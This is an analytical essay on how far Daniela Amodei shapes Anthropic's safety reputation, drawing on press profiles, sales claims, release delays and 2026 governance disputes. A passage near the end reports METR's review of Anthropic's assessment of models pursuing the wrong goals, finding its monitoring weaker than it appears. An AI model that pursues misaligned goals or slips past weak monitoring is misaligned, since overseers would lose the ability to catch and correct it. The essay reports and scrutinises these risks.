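Reporters credit Daniela Amodei with a lot of influence on Anthropic's reputation for safety, but they show only part of it. She has clearly spoken for the company on safety in public since at least 2022. She also argues that safety helps sell Claude, but other executives argue this too, and the evidence for it is mixed. It is much less clear whether she shapes safety decisions, such as when to release a model. When reporters name a person behind such a decision, they usually name Dario.

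Profiles tend not to distinguish between these kinds of influence. But how often or how well an executive speaks for a company doesn't reliably show how much say she has in its decisions.

### Two profiles from 2023

In April 2023 Stephanie Palazzolo profiled Daniela for Business Insider, under a headline about her plans to make trust and safety "a feature, not a bug". For most internet companies, trust and safety is a cost because it means paying staff to turn customers away, whereas a feature gives customers a reason to buy. The headline is evidence of what she intended when Anthropic had only just begun to sell Claude.

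Mark Sullivan's Fast Company profile that September had a bolder headline, *How Anthropic's Daniela Amodei is keeping AI from spinning out of control*. The business technology site Cloud Wars drew a more ordinary account of her work from the interview. She told Fast Company that she oversaw "the majority of day-to-day management of the company". Cloud Wars adds that she worked with trust and safety research groups, and that her teams tried to keep Claude accurate and stop it from making things up. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is a better product and probably a safer one, but that is a much smaller achievement than the one in the headline.

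Cloud Wars also reports that, as an engineering manager at OpenAI, she led two technical teams, one working on language and one on generating music, and oversaw a technical safety team. Other accounts of her career leave this out. It places her closer to safety research than they do, though still as a manager.

### What she says in public

Her public statements on safety are easy to document. In March 2022, a year before Claude went on sale, she and Dario appeared on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The topics listed for the episode, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), include why they founded the company and how the survival of humanity fits into its work. Quartz reports that at a Bloomberg conference she explained Anthropic's focus on safety by pointing to social media, which had brought "a lot of good"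 but also "a lot of harms". In January 2026 she went on the podcast of the investment firm Sixth Street (2026) to explain where AI stood, and said that people inside Anthropic felt its latest models were a big step up.

Both siblings spoke at the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hinchliffe reports that Dario talked about curing disease, advancing science and economic growth, then about the most frightening risks of AI and how to prevent them. Daniela talked about users who had saved time with Claude, including a school principal in Brazil and a Massachusetts firm, founded in 1852, that makes police badges. She also described Anthropic's culture as "weird" and said one big reason for selling shares was to have more people "invested in building AI well".

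She then told people who were uneasy about AI, "This technology needs you—not your trust, not your use, but your voice." It is a good line, and an unusual one for a company's president at a share sale, but it is unclear how those people could use their voice. Buying shares would give them little say, because the founders had kept just over half of the votes.

Hinchliffe reads too much into the speech by writing that it gave another view of the parts of the company that Daniela oversees. Daniela may well oversee those parts, but a speech shows what a company wants said and whom it trusts to say it. Here, Anthropic had its chief executive discuss catastrophe and its president discuss daily life and address people's doubts.

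She has probably had little effect on the public's view of Anthropic so far, because the public hardly knows her. She may have more effect on business customers, whom she meets in person.

### Does safety sell?

At WIRED's Big Interview event, Daniela made the commercial case for safety by comparing AI companies to carmakers, according to *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a copy of WIRED's report on celebsover50.pages.dev. A video of a crash-test dummy flying through a car window is shocking, she said, but a buyer who learns that the maker improved the car because of that test may want it more. She said businesses that build their work around Claude know that it makes fewer things up and produces less harmful content, and asked why they would choose a competitor that scores lower. In her view, this was how Anthropic was setting "minimum safety standards"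 for the market.

Fortune's December 2025 cover story makes the same argument with numbers. Under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Kahn writes that safety is a persuasive selling point for businesses, many of which feel that Claude is harder to trick into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. Anthropic said it had more than 300,000 business customers. The number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in a year. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes the survey. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own investors are better evidence. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion in revenue from businesses that build its models into their own products, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion.

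These figures show that businesses were buying Claude, but not why. Kahn gives another reason in the same article, writing that Claude was winning customers "largely because it performs better than rivals", above all at writing code. Of the people the article cites at four companies that use Claude, only Nick Johnston of Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic, gives security as the reason. He says customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce closer to Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. The design company Figma chose Claude for its code, IBM wanted help with old programming languages, and the drug company Novo Nordisk cut the time it takes to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, was also offering Claude to its customers.

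To show that safety caused the sales, Kahn would have needed evidence such as businesses preferring the safer of two equally capable models. The article contains nothing close to this. Johnston's account still has some value, because banks and hospitals have good reasons to care about leaks, and Kahn adds that independent safety tests support their impression of Claude.

Part of the trouble is that "safety" covers so much here. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and described the test as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" If safety includes doing the job properly, then of course it sells. That leaves open whether a company also gains when it delays a model or makes it refuse more requests.

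Dario's remarks suggest that this kind of safety costs money. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff". In October he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February, but until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Dario wrote. He also said Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this against the company in sales pitches.

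Daniela sounded more cheerful in her talk at Stanford's business school that spring. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) quotes her as saying that being in business "doesn't have to be in tension with doing good". The siblings don't quite contradict each other, because a company can profit from being reliable and lose money by being cautious. But only caution that loses money tests whether the company puts safety first, and the strongest evidence of it is Dario's list of losses, which is the company's own account of its virtues.

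Reporters haven't shown that the commercial strategy was Daniela's idea, either. A line beneath the headline of Kahn's article credits both founders with making Claude the AI that many companies prefer. In the article, Dario explains why safety and business go together, Jensen explains what customers want, and the head of safeguards explains how Anthropic protects the model. Jack Clark, another founder, told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's "essential bet" was that "a safer technology makes more money". The Business Insider headline is a year older, so Daniela was making a version of the argument early, but that doesn't show she was the first at Anthropic to make it.

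### Whose decisions made the reputation?

TIME's 2024 profile of the company, also called *Inside Anthropic*, attributes much of Anthropic's good reputation to one decision. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, but Dario feared that releasing it would start a race to build more dangerous systems, so he held it back for more testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety above money and fame, and TIME's reporter, Billy Perrigo, found that this reputation had mostly lasted.

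Perrigo spent three days at Anthropic's offices and interviewed Dario and nine senior employees. He presents holding Claude back as Dario's decision and doesn't say whom Dario consulted. The profile quotes Daniela only about her childhood with Dario. She recalls that as a toddler he spent whole days counting as high as he could, and that both of them grew up feeling an "immense responsibility" to improve the world.

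The pattern was much the same in September 2026, when Dario published the essay calling for a slowdown. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him arguing that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to examine its safety practices (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026).

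Daniela may still have had a part in these decisions. Journalists tend to attribute a company's choices to its chief executive, and seven founders who have worked together for years presumably discuss a decision to give up billions of dollars before one of them makes it. But a profile that credits her with Anthropic's caution needs an example of something she stopped, delayed or changed, and reporters have several such examples for Dario.

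### A question of governance

In January 2025 Anthropic hired Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hiring in Fortune the following month, in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risks, and had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Two people with direct knowledge told Fortune that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for which safeguards it must have as its models become more powerful.

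An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this, saying that Karnofsky was "a member of the technical staff" who worked on the policy and on other safety planning for highly advanced AI, and who reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

Her husband's experience fits the job, so the concern is about supervision. The policy is supposed to restrain the company, including its president, and a colleague might hesitate to criticise the work of the president's husband. Having him report to Kaplan, not to his wife, is the usual safeguard. That safeguard would be weaker if Kaplan himself reports to Daniela, which nobody has confirmed. In its reply in Mathews and Goldman, Anthropic doesn't say whether she took part in hiring her husband or steps aside from decisions about his work.

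The hiring doesn't show how much influence Daniela herself has on safety. Karnofsky had worked on the subject for years, and she may or may not share his views on the policy.

### The disputes of 2026

Fortune's 2026 ranking of powerful women connects Daniela with the Pentagon dispute. Kahn reports that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year, $200 million contract in July 2025 to develop national security prototypes. By early 2026 the two were in open conflict over using AI for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Dario has called both uses red lines, and argues that democracies should use AI to defend themselves but not in ways that undermine their values.

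Fortune called a reputation for safety and trust crucial in Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, but doesn't say to whom it was crucial or what Daniela did. The reputation may have helped with customers and staff who liked to see the company hold its position, but it can't have helped much with the Pentagon, which was objecting to Anthropic's limits. Cox, in a profile of Daniela, names Dario as the one who sparred with the defence secretary.

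Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did. It dropped these unilateral commitments in February 2026, a decision that is much harder to reconcile with its reputation. Two years earlier, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had said in *Inside Anthropic* that voluntary promises like these "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

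Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, and wanted to show that it was "open for business". Khlaaf also thinks that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harm. People have already used Claude to commit fraud, to try to write malware and to steal data from the Mexican government. Preventing such misuse is trust and safety work, the area that profiles most often connect with Daniela, so her next interviewer could fairly ask her about it.

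Dario's defence is what he calls the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by building AI responsibly, but that this works only if the company stays among the leaders. Constantin reports that he set this out in October, in the same post as his nine decisions, in answer to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had complained about the company's response to criticism of a leaked AI bill it had drafted. Dario conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

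The argument explains why Anthropic would not want to promise to stop alone, but the strategy also gives the company a reason to be less cautious whenever caution threatens its lead. The Mythos delay is the best evidence for Dario's side, since Anthropic held the models back for four months, starting in the same month it gave up its commitments to pause. Anthropic can still act carefully without those commitments, but outsiders have less to hold it to.

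That October, METR (2026), a group that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals was low as of July. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

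That is worse for Anthropic's reputation than the agreement on low risk suggests. If the models are safe mostly because of what they can't do, the risk will grow as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. But it counts in Anthropic's favour that METR saw material the public couldn't and was free to publish criticism of it.

On 18 November, the day before the share listing, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The center's newsletter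 *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signers want AI built faster, so they can't all have had the same complaint. Still, the headline of Fortune's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) soon described an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

Daniela appealed to people uneasy about AI the day after the statement. In Hinchliffe's account of the speech, she addressed the public in general and didn't mention the signers or their charges. Twelve days after the statement, Dario presented policy proposals and described Anthropic's internal safety work (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

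In these reports Dario, not Daniela, quarrels with the defence secretary, answers Calvin and presents the company's safety plans. Reporters don't link her to the limits that Anthropic set for the Pentagon, the end of its commitments to pause or the risk report that METR criticised. She chairs the board, but that doesn't show whether she argued for the February decision, argued against it or left it to others, and reporters don't say.
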